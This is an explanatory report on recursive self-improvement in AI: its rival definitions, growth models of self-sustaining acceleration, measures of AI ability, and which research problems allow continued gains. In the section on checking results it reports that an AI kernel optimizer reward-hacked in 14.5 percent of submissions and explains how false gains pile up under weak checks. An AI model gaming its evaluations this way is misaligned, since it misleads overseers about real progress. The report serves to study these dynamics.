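# Which research problems AI can keep advancing, and how recursive self-improvement would be tested

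## What continual gains and recursive self-improvement mean

AI systems now do research work that people would otherwise do, including choosing and running experiments, and some of this work is research on AI itself. In autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an AI agent edits a program that trains a small language model, runs the training for five minutes, keeps the change if the model's score improved, and repeats the process. *karpathy/autoresearch*, a guide to the project, gives a pace of about 100 experiments a night.

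An agent here is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. The model's harness is the code around it that manages its search, memory, tools and checking.

People often confuse two questions about such a loop: whether it keeps producing useful results, and whether those results make the researcher better at getting the next ones. A problem offers continual gains if, for example, the thirtieth night of work still turns up changes worth keeping and worth the resources spent finding them. Autoresearch could keep finding such changes without becoming a better researcher. The agent that edits the program is a separate model from the small one being trained, so its overnight findings improve how the small model trains but leave the agent unchanged.

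Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI who did most to spread the term "recursive self-improvement", illustrated the same distinction with a bond. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a friend hears about compound interest, buys a ten-year bond for $10,000 that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500 each year. If he keeps rolling the bond over, the income will continue forever but never grow. If he reinvested the income at the same 5 percent, he would earn about $2,060 in the thirtieth year. According to the wiki of LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early debate, an agent able to improve its own ability to improve will get "exponentially more" from each step. That goes too far, since the next improvement may also be harder to find.

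A loop can even feed on itself and still stop. A compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, can compile its own source code. The new copy runs faster, but it knows the same tricks as the old one, so a second pass gains nothing. This is a bounded improvement: a gain that levels off because the problem, the method or the measure has a ceiling. (For the compiler, it is the method.)

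### Three shapes of progress

Suppose a research effort starts with a score of 100 and the first round raises it by 10 percent. After that, the growth rate might fall by one percentage point each round until it reaches zero, stay at 10 percent, or rise by one point each round.

| Round | Levels off | Steady rate | Rising rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 122 |
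| 3 | 129 | 133 | 137 |
| 5 | 147 | 161 | 176 |
| 10 | 170 | 259 | 386 |
| 20 | 170 | 673 | 3,445 |

By round 20 the columns are easy to tell apart, but after three rounds a measurement accurate to within 5 percent could not reliably distinguish them, and measurements of AI ability are usually much less accurate than that. Fitting a more complex curve doesn't help. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page maintained by the AI testing organization METR, explains that the left side of an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in early data can produce very different ceilings. Forecasts of accelerating progress have the same problem. METR (2026) cites a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project in which changing one assumption, how sharply the trend bends upward, could move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

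A rising curve would not show what caused the rise. A company that doubles its staff and chips every year may well speed up without any help from AI. Self-sustaining acceleration is therefore defined more narrowly, as AI progress that speeds up while human labor, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive the formal condition for it and add that the condition may hold for a while and then lapse.

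### From Good's machine to Yudkowsky's term

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described the idea of recursive self-improvement in 1965, decades before any system could attempt it. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which collects what writers since Good have meant by the term, opens with his passage.

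Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* states a step that Good left implicit, that the first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. This chain need not lead to an explosion. If each machine is only a slightly better designer than the last, and the next improvement is much harder to make, the improvements get smaller and smaller. The argument needs a further premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers named the "proportionality thesis" in 2010. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This is an empirical claim and could be false. Cunningham and colleagues raise the economic version of this objection, that Good's explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

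The phrase "recursive self-improvement" came later. Its origin is unclear, though Yudkowsky may have coined it in 2001. He had in mind a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself. According to the summary in the LessWrong rerun of *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he argued in December 2008 that a process good at improving other processes should either flatline or take off when applied to itself, with almost no chance of anything like human-scale progress in between. The argument has some merit, because with all outside inputs fixed, growth is perfectly steady only if the gains from better researchers exactly offset the increasing difficulty of the problems. But real AI companies keep adding people and chips, and this growing effort can hold a trend steady for years while ideas get harder to find. Steady progress in such a company is therefore weak evidence about whether progress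 would speed up or slow down without the extra effort.

Some writers think the term has since drifted from its original meaning. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, argues that Yudkowsky meant a single running AI that rewrites its own thinking procedure, not a company whose AI systems do AI research. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, calls these the "hard" and "easy" versions. In the easy version, AI systems replace human researchers and develop other, better AI systems. In the hard version, the new system keeps the memories and goals of the old one. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" is, and doubts that gains on tasks a computer can grade, such as coding, would also produce the other abilities that recursive self-improvement would need.

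### The rival definitions

AI researchers mostly argue about the word "recursive". The Attack Surface, a newsletter that interviewed a group of them, found that they accept that AI can improve AI development but disagree about whether the improvements will compound into a runaway process and, if so, how soon.

In 2026 two researchers at METR classified how people were using the term "recursive self-improvement". All the uses involve some feedback from what models can do to how models improve. For Karpathy, Elon Musk and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, any such feedback counts. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, use the term only when an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

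The choice of definition matters because the same facts can support both "it is already here" and "it has not begun". If any feedback counts, almost any technology in human history might qualify as recursive self-improvement, as Cunningham and colleagues remark. Favaro and Clark wrote in June 2026 that their version had not arrived. Lambert's version is a claim about the shape of a curve, which is hard to judge from early data.

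Full automation and acceleration can also occur separately. Cunningham's collection of definitions includes milestones by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who uses "adequacy" for the point when machines can just barely keep a sector producing without people, and "supremacy" for the point when removing the people would raise productivity. A company at bare adequacy could have an AI that builds its own successor unaided and still progress more slowly than it did with its staff. Progress could also speed up while hundreds of people still work there. Clark seems to have noticed this too, since he has distinguished a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of the AI labs.

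The METR researchers responded by giving up the term for technical purposes and asking how strong the feedback is. This report keeps the term and uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean a process in which an AI system helps produce a successor that is better at producing the next one, and so on. This is stricter than "any feedback", because a successor that only writes better poems would not qualify, and looser than full automation, because people may still do much of the work. The definition does not require the process to speed up overall, which is called "self-sustaining acceleration".

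The definition also implies a recursive gain that could be measured. This is how much less a successor spends to make a comparable further improvement, or how much larger an improvement it makes at the same cost. For example, if one system uses $1,000 of computing power to find a 5 percent saving in training cost, and its successor finds a comparable further saving for $800, the recursive gain is $200.

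Most published work on "self-improving" AI keeps the standard for improvement fixed. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and classifies nearly all of them as bounded self-refinement, in which a fixed, external evaluator scores the system's attempts. The evaluator might be a proof checker, a set of software tests or a human rater. In the survey's other category, open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or the process of improvement, and no fixed external standard remains. A single annotator classified the papers. AI companies also publish only some of their work, so the proportion may not hold for the most advanced research.

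Gains that are "bounded" in their sense, by a fixed evaluator, need not run out soon, and a system working against one may well become better at finding improvements. A fixed outside test is about the only way to detect this. A long list of successes would not be enough. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in a survey also titled *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, warn that repeated optimization alone does not establish recursive improvement. In the studies they reviewed, systems kept useful changes and, in limited settings, became better at producing later ones, but they found nothing that establishes reliably accelerating self-improvement.

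### What goes into AI research

How much a better AI researcher speeds up AI research depends on what else the work needs. People choose problems and judge results. Research also takes computing power, both to try out ideas (experiment compute) and to train the final model (training compute), and models need data. The newest input is AI labor, the work that agents do, and running the agents takes additional computing power.

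Cunningham and colleagues join these inputs into a loop. Human and AI labor, aided by experiments, raise algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. By one simple measure, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, algorithmic progress brought a 700-fold improvement by 2026. Higher algorithmic efficiency, together with training compute and data, yields a more capable model, which supplies better AI labor for the next round.

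Any of these inputs can become a bottleneck. Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a day worth testing and enough chips to test twelve. If agents raise the number of ideas to a hundred, the laboratory can still test only twelve. It may choose better ideas to test, but its output will not grow tenfold. How much a shortage limits progress depends on how well a plentiful input can substitute for a scarce one, which is still disputed for AI research.

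### Two scales of ability

Judging whether a successor is "better" requires a scale for comparing models released at different times. A single benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they reach the top score, so the research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who took different tests. It uses the pattern of scores to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability at the same time.

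Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful, because Epoch AI fixed the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. Models without that ability had gained 6 points a year. The index has the same faults as its benchmarks, above all that developers can train for them. The scores are also not precise enough to justify their decimals. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 162 with a 90 percent interval from 159 to 166, and the best models take more than five months to gain as many points as that interval spans.

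METR's time horizon uses a more intuitive unit, human working time. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then has an AI agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the time the professionals needed. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the agent is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take professionals two hours. It doesn't mean that the agent works alone for two hours, or that it can do half of every two-hour job. GPT-5 has a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take professionals between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

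METR's measure is weakest on long tasks, which are the ones that matter for the newest models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the current version, has 228 tasks. Only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for just five of those; the rest are estimates. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The horizon of models since 2023 doubled every 165 days with the old set and every 131 days with the new one. For Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, Understanding AI reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR has warned since May 2026 that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable. The measure has reached its ceiling, so a flat line there would not be evidence that the models had stopped improving.

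The tasks also have clearer instructions than most real work and are scored automatically. The results do not transfer directly to other fields. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve viewing and operating a computer screen than for software tasks.

When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. The same progress can therefore be linear on the ECI and exponential in time horizon, so calling the rate "steady" or "rising" is meaningless without naming the scale. Neither scale measures the speed of research. METR explains that converting a time horizon into a speedup would also require knowing how long people spend writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing the remaining work by hand.

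## Growth models: when AI research feeds its own acceleration

Converting a model's ability into a speed of research takes a theory of how research works. The economist Charles Jones proposed one in 1995, and several recent models of self-improving AI build on it. Cunningham and colleagues apply his law of motion to algorithmic efficiency:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, L is the amount of research labor, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast. The exponent β accounts for progress getting harder as the easy ideas are used up. If β were zero, the same staff could keep raising efficiency by the same percentage every year.

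Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed staff and a β of 0.5, the growth rate halves when efficiency quadruples. To keep growth steady, the staff must keep growing, as it has in industries from farming to semiconductors. The ratio λ/β measures the returns to research, meaning how fast a technology improves relative to the growth in research effort. If effort grows by 10 percent a year, the technology can also improve by 10 percent a year when the ratio is 1, but by only 5 percent when it is 0.5.

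### Closing the loop

In Jones's equation, better technology does not supply more researchers. Cunningham and colleagues add AI ability as an input to research because better AI might do so, and they begin by holding training compute fixed. A gain in efficiency then changes how hard the next idea is to find and also produces a more capable model that can help find it.

The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the others stay fixed. Elasticities along a chain multiply. Suppose that 1 percent more efficiency gives 2 percent more ability, and that 1 percent more ability makes research progress 0.3 percent faster. The loop through AI then adds 0.6 percent. If the direct effect of past progress (1 − β in Jones's equation) is 0.3, the total elasticity is 0.9. Self-sustaining acceleration requires a total above one:

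direct effect of A on progress + (effect of A on ability × effect of ability on progress) > 1

The threshold is one because when a technology is 1 percent better, its yearly improvement must also be 1 percent larger to keep the same growth rate. Small differences around one matter a great deal. If the total elasticity stays at E, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−E) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling always takes one year.

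| Total elasticity | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 years | 1.74 years | 3.48 years | 20.2 years |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 years | 0.57 years | 0.29 years | 5.8 years |

At 0.8, progress never stops, but each doubling takes about 1.15 times as long as the last. At 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last, so the times for infinitely many doublings add up to 7.7 years. Mathematicians call the end of that period a singularity. Almost no one who works with these models expects a real quantity to reach it, and they generally assume that some limit missing from the equation would slow growth first.

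The loop is simplest when AI can already do everything a human researcher does. Doubling efficiency then lets the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers, so L rises in proportion to A, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. That exponent is greater than 1 whenever λ is greater than β, meaning the returns to research are above 1. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote the Forethought paper on intelligence explosions, objects that this is an explosion of AI labor and not of intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter.

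### A first calibration

AI cannot yet do everything a human researcher does, so Cunningham and colleagues need to know how much research effort today's models add. They combine human researchers, AI agents and experiment compute into a single quantity, research effort, and rearrange the condition into a product of three numbers:

returns to research × effect of ability on research effort × effect of efficiency on ability > 1

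They put the returns to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have the staff of the leading companies and the stock of AI chips. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to estimate the effect of efficiency on ability. Plotting models' ECI scores against the logarithm of their training compute gives a slope of about 6.5, so doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same number of points.

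With these two values, the remaining number must exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional ECI point must add about 15 percent to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive. This is a demanding requirement because, at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured, better models alone would have to multiply research effort more than eightfold every year.

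The actual figure seems to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the coding agent Claude Code came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic staff surveyed for the technical report on another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, estimated their own speedup at about fourfold, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. Even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only about 9 percent per point, and reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain over those 16 points.

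### How far to trust the 15 percent

Other published estimates can close the gap between 9 and 15 percent. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and others for pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In 2026 Ho estimated progress across the whole training process at tenfold a year. If that is right, and research inputs still only tripled, the returns to research are about 2 and the threshold drops to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough.

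The calibration could also be wrong in the other direction. It in effect ignores the growth in agents, because outsiders don't know how the companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and agents. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than an estimate based on staff and chips would show, which would mean lower returns and a higher threshold.

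Cunningham and colleagues consider the 6.5 the best measured of the three numbers. But it depends on better algorithms and more computing power being interchangeable, and they cite evidence against this. By one estimate, pretraining algorithms have improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones, so some ideas may help only at large scale. The paper's appendix works through an extreme case in which better algorithms raise ability only up to a limit set by the available chips, and going further requires more chips.

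Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that they have almost no evidence for the effect of ability on research effort, which is the weakest part of their argument. The survey asked people how much faster they work, but research needs more than labor, so total effort should rise by less than the reported speedup. They also offer a way to estimate the effect without a survey. If the work that agents do depends on how capable they are and how much computing power runs them, the effect of ability equals the share of research spending that goes to running agents, multiplied by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3. On those figures, running agents would have to take up at least half of all research spending to reach the 15 percent threshold. However, the factor is based on work from 2023 and combines studies that used different tasks and models.

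The 9 percent is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return on each point has been rising. They say the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the fourfold gain came as one doubling over the first 12 points and another over the last four. The average would still be 9 percent, but each of the last four points would add about 17 percent, above the threshold. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who both worked on the paper, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the calibration is "very loose and meant to be a first draft", and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

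A shortage of computing power could stop the rise by leaving the agents waiting for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labor can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two versions of their model gave diverging results.

### The reproduction number

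An epidemic grows when each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar reproduction number for advances in AI research:

R = χ × a / σ

The strength of the feedback, a, is how much a small advance in AI systems' research ability would raise the productivity of later AI research if nothing got in the way. Some of that benefit is lost because people have to check the agents' results, test them and build them into the next model, and χ is the fraction that remains. The advance also uses up some of the easier ideas, and σ is how much harder further progress becomes as a result.

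For example, if an advance could raise research productivity by 6 percent but half of the benefit is lost, productivity rises by only 3 percent. If the remaining problems are 4 percent harder, R is 0.75, and the effect of the advance fades over successive generations of models. If the company gets better at testing and using what its agents find, so that 80 percent of the benefit survives, R rises to 1.2 and the effect of each advance grows, even though the models are no more capable. Burtsev therefore ties the start of self-amplifying improvement to the whole research process, including the people in it, and not to any particular level of intelligence.

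A company could cross this threshold without noticing. A small lead stays the same when R is exactly 1 and grows very slowly when R is slightly above 1. Burtsev's simulations assume a six-month delay before an advance feeds back into research. With their starting values, an R of 1.1 makes a small lead grow by about 0.8 percent a year, which no existing measure of AI ability could detect.

Fast progress also doesn't show that R is above 1. Hiring more people and buying more chips speeds up the feedback, but it also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so R stays the same in Burtsev's basic model. Progress can also accelerate for reasons other than feedback. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and developers began to focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.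 These new training methods are a likelier cause than feedback, since AI was not clearly speeding up engineers even in early 2025.

Feedback can speed up progress even if R never reaches 1. In Burtsev's simulation, reaching an ability level labelled AGI (artificial general intelligence) takes 24 years without feedback. Weak feedback that keeps R below 1 cuts this to about 21 years. Feedback six times as strong cuts it to 13 years, although R peaks only slightly above 1 and falls back well before AGI. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has directly measured the strength of the feedback or how quickly the problems get harder.

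R falls back in the simulations because progress gets steeply harder as ability nears the limit of what current methods can achieve. A new architecture or training method could raise the limit and push R up again, so acceleration might come in several bursts with slower periods between them.

Measuring one laboratory at a time could also miss the threshold. Suppose each advance at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 of a further advance at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other, through published papers, shared tools and people changing jobs. Measured alone, each laboratory has an R of 0.7, below the threshold of 1, but R for the pair is 1.1.

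### How short a cycle can get

In Burtsev's model, a lead can grow by at most a factor of R per cycle, however many researchers and chips a company adds, because an advance cannot help until the successor that contains it is running. Ord applies the same point more generally to equations like Jones's, which treat feedback as continuous, as if each small gain in efficiency immediately sped up research. In reality, one system has to build the next before the gain can help.

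Growth to infinity in finite time, which Ord calls singular growth, requires the time per cycle to shrink toward zero. If every cycle took at least a week, only a finite number would fit before any given date, and each would add a finite amount, so ability could not reach infinity by that date even if the gains per cycle grew enormously. The cycles also have to shrink fast enough that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Cycles of a year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on would all fit into two years. But if they took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length would eventually exceed any number of years, and growth would not be singular.

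The size of the gains hardly matters by comparison. If infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time, adding the same fixed amount in each cycle is enough to produce unbounded growth within that time.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described such a process in 1985. If AIs took over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling in speed took the usual two years, they would then think twice as fast. The next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and the speed would become infinite after four years. Ord objects that each doubling has needed more labor and capital than the last, and that a new generation of chips takes a certain time to make however fast its designers think.

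The same problem affects the path with an elasticity of 1.2 in the earlier table, where the nineteenth doubling of efficiency takes a month and the fortieth takes less than two days. If a company needs at least a month to train and test a successor, growth can't follow the curve all the way to a singularity. Growth could still be faster than exponential, because a single cycle might bring much more than one doubling.

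Some cycles are already very short. An agent can rewrite its own harness in seconds, while improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking technology would take decades. But Ord expects the fastest cycles to run out of improvements soon if everything else stays the same, since each covers only a small part of what makes AI better at research. He thinks it plausible that growth would speed up as AI takes over from people, settle into a faster exponential once the cycles can't get any shorter, and eventually level off.

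This would not make the process slow or safe. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### When AI pays for its own chips

The models discussed so far hold computing power fixed, but better AI also brings in money that can buy more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026, NBER working paper) models this economic loop together with the technological one. In the model, AI does some of the work in every part of the economy, including research on software and chips. Output rises, and people invest some of the extra output in more computing power, which runs more AI workers and trains better models. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

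In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that AI would need to do only 13 percent of the tasks in each sector to set off explosive growth. Research on computer hardware matters most, because its returns have historically been much higher than those of other fields. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods and services. In one simulation, the economy reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere.

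Both results assume that tasks only humans can do never become a bottleneck. If they do, adding more AI workers helps less and less, and growth gradually slows. Davidson and colleagues regard such bottlenecks as an important feature of the economics of AI. They find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but the outcome then depends on the speed of automation rather than on the 13 percent figure. They also point out that an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach the singularity.

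The economic loop is probably slower than the purely technological one, since companies have to build data centers and chip factories and connect them to power. Acceleration from the economic loop would also not be self-sustaining in the narrow sense, because computing power would be growing too.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but investors rather than customers still pay for most of their spending. The loop therefore depends largely, for now, on what investors expect AI to earn. The effect on the wider economy is much weaker. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that the paper cites, nine in ten reported that AI had not changed their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

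### What the models cannot settle

A measured elasticity describes only the range of ability over which it was measured. The table above assumes that elasticity stays constant, but in a real process it could fall from 1.2 this year to 0.7 in three years as the process runs short of chips or ideas. It could also rise from 0.8 to 1.3 as agents learn to do the parts of research that now need people. Ord shows that whether growth ends in a singularity depends on the entire future relationship between ability and progress. He concludes that no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about its shape. An elasticity above one is therefore only weak evidence for an explosion, and he recommends also tracking how elasticity changes and how short the cycles can get.

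The measurements are not precise enough for the models. At a total elasticity of 0.95, each doubling of efficiency takes about 3.5 percent longer than the last, and at 1.05 it takes about 3.5 percent less time. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to know the pace of algorithmic progress to within a few percent over several doublings. Current estimates range from 1.5-fold a year for pretraining at small scale to tenfold a year for the whole training process.

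The models also assume a value for the most important relationship, how much a gain in AI ability speeds up research. Estimating that value requires data, most of which the AI companies hold. Cunningham and colleagues propose that the companies randomly assign teams different amounts of research labor and experiment compute, then compare their progress. If that costs too much, the companies could ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

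## Which features of a research problem let gains continue

The growth models reduce the difficulty of research to a few exponents, but research problems differ, and an agent that has stalled on one may still be finding improvements on another. Several features explain much of the difference: how much improvement is still possible, what resources it takes to test an idea and check the result, whether past results help predict new ones, and how much progress depends on things that AI does not improve. It also matters whether results from small experiments hold at large scale, and whether solving one problem opens up others.

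### How close the ceiling is

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics chip. It can't run faster than the chip's arithmetic units and memory allow. If a kernel already reaches 50 percent of that limit, as in an example from Cunningham and colleagues, its speed can at most double, no matter how good the optimizer is. At 80 percent, its speed can increase by at most 25 percent.

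In *SOL-ExecBench*, NVIDIA researchers Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) measured how much faster kernels could get. They took 235 kernel problems from 124 AI models and calculated the shortest time in which the chip could do each job. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches a reference version and 1.0 if it reaches the hardware limit. The kernels written by their own AI optimizer had a median score of 0.732, so it had already achieved a good part of the possible gain. The hardware limits how much each kernel can improve, but new chips and new kinds of AI model keep creating kernels that nobody has optimized yet.

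Other problems have no known ceiling nearby, or none at all. *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, a draft essay by Cunningham, cites a 2021 study by Sherry and Thompson that found virtually no progress in nearly half of all families of algorithms. Another 14 percent had improved by orders of magnitude more than computer hardware. Cunningham suggests that past growth is the best guide to future growth, but this can fail near a limit. He gives the example of methods for sending data over a noisy channel, which are now very close to the theoretical maximum.

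### What it costs to check a result

An agent that tries hundreds of changes has to find out which ones worked. It can test a kernel by running it, timing it and comparing its output with a correct one. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are this easy to check, as in making trained models run more efficiently, and to help less with developing new model architectures.

A check can be easy to run but unreliable. Lin and colleagues flagged 14.5 percent of their agent's submissions for reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Unreliable checks do more damage as real improvements run out. Suppose 10 of an agent's first 1,000 ideas are real improvements and the check wrongly accepts 1 percent of the others. The agent then keeps about 10 real improvements and 10 false ones. If only one of the next 1,000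 ideas is a real improvement, the agent keeps that one and about 10 more false ones, so the score goes on rising after progress has almost stopped.

The score may also be the wrong one to optimize. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), a study of agents working on two linked machine-learning systems, calls this the most fundamental open problem, because current models do not reliably check whether a metric is the right one.

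In mathematics, how easily a result can be checked depends on its form. Proofs in ordinary language still need manual inspection, according to *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research. If a proof is in a formal language, a computer can check every step, and people only have to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted. Where computers can't do this work, checking may limit progress. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) quotes Jerry Tworek's argument that as agents get better at generating research, the bottleneck moves to verifying it.

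### Time and money per experiment

Training runs in Karpathy's autoresearch last five minutes, so an agent working around the clock could run about 6,000 experiments in three weeks. One of the two systems in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* needed 9 to 19 hours per iteration, which allows 26 to 56 in the same time. With so few attempts, the choice of experiment matters much more, but the agent did not weigh what it might learn from a run against the computing power it would use. The paper still estimates that agents saved about eight weeks of engineering work across the two systems. Part of their value was in showing that no amount of tuning would remove one trade-off.

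### When intelligence can replace trials

A better researcher might need fewer experiments, but only if earlier results help to predict later ones. Cunningham pictures each possible design as a place on a map, where the height of the ground shows how well that design works. The researcher can't see the ground and learns the height of a place only by testing the design there.

On a random landscape, each height is independent of the others. Cunningham's examples include discovering viruses and reading the exact sequence of a genome. The researcher only has to remember which places are already tested, so more intelligence does not help. On a rugged landscape, nearby places have similar heights but distant ones are unrelated. A fairly simple rule is enough to use this information, so intelligence is again not what limits progress. On a regular landscape, a hidden pattern connects distant places,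 as in protein folding or the search for candidate drugs. A better learner can use all the earlier results to predict the heights of places nobody has tested.

Suppose that one of 10,000 designs works. If the problem has no structure, even the most intelligent researcher needs about 5,000 tests on average. If a pattern in earlier results rules out 99 percent of the designs, the average falls to about 50.

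Blind search can keep producing gains if it occasionally finds an extremely good result. The economist Samuel Kortum modeled research in 1997 as a series of random draws, and Cunningham summarizes the implications for three distributions of quality. If quality has an upper bound, gains shrink toward zero. If very good results are exponentially rare, the best result so far grows with the logarithm of the number of trials, so it takes a million trials to double the best result of the first 1,000. If exceptional results are more common than that (a "thick tail"), the best result grows as a power of the number of trials. With a power of 0.5, for example, quadrupling the number of trials always doubles the best result.

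Cunningham uses the landscapes to argue that AI can be useful even where evaluation is expensive. He attributes the opposite view to Jeff Dean and Demis Hassabis of Google. AI can make tests cheaper, but it can also help researchers choose which tests to run. Choosing well saves the most when each test is expensive, as with drugs or large training runs. The argument seems right for regular landscapes, but a model must learn the pattern from earlier results, and fields with expensive tests have fewer results to learn from. Cunningham counts algorithm optimization as regular, but he assigns problems to landscapes by judgment rather than measurement.

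### Parts that AI does not improve

Suppose training a model requires two processes whose computing costs add up. Cunningham and colleagues write the overall efficiency A as

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

where A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes. If both start at 1, each process costs one unit and the total is 2. A tenfold gain in A2 cuts the total to 1.1, which makes the whole about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if the second process became free, the first would still cost one unit, so the whole could only double.

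Each further percentage gain in A2 also raises A by less. At the start, raising A2 by 1 percent raises A by 0.5 percent, but after the tenfold gain it raises A by only 0.09 percent. A feedback loop that depends on A2 can therefore sustain its own acceleration at first and then become too weak to do so. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and it stalls unless AI starts improving the other process too.

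*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by Benjamin Jones (2025), extends this reasoning to all the tasks in a research field. (He is not the Charles Jones of the growth equation.) In his model, the effect of AI depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest, which the parameter θ represents. When θ is −1, progress follows the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs, which depends mostly on the weakest tasks. Amdahl's law, the rule for how much one faster component speeds up a whole computer system, has the same form.

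If θ = −1 and machines account for a third of research spending, making machines infinitely productive at the tasks they already do would make progress only 2.25 times as fast. Removing the delay from those tasks speeds progress up by a factor of 1.5, and spending their share of the budget on the human tasks multiplies it by another 1.5. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, because microscopes, particle accelerators and other equipment do the rest, the limit is 1.44 times.

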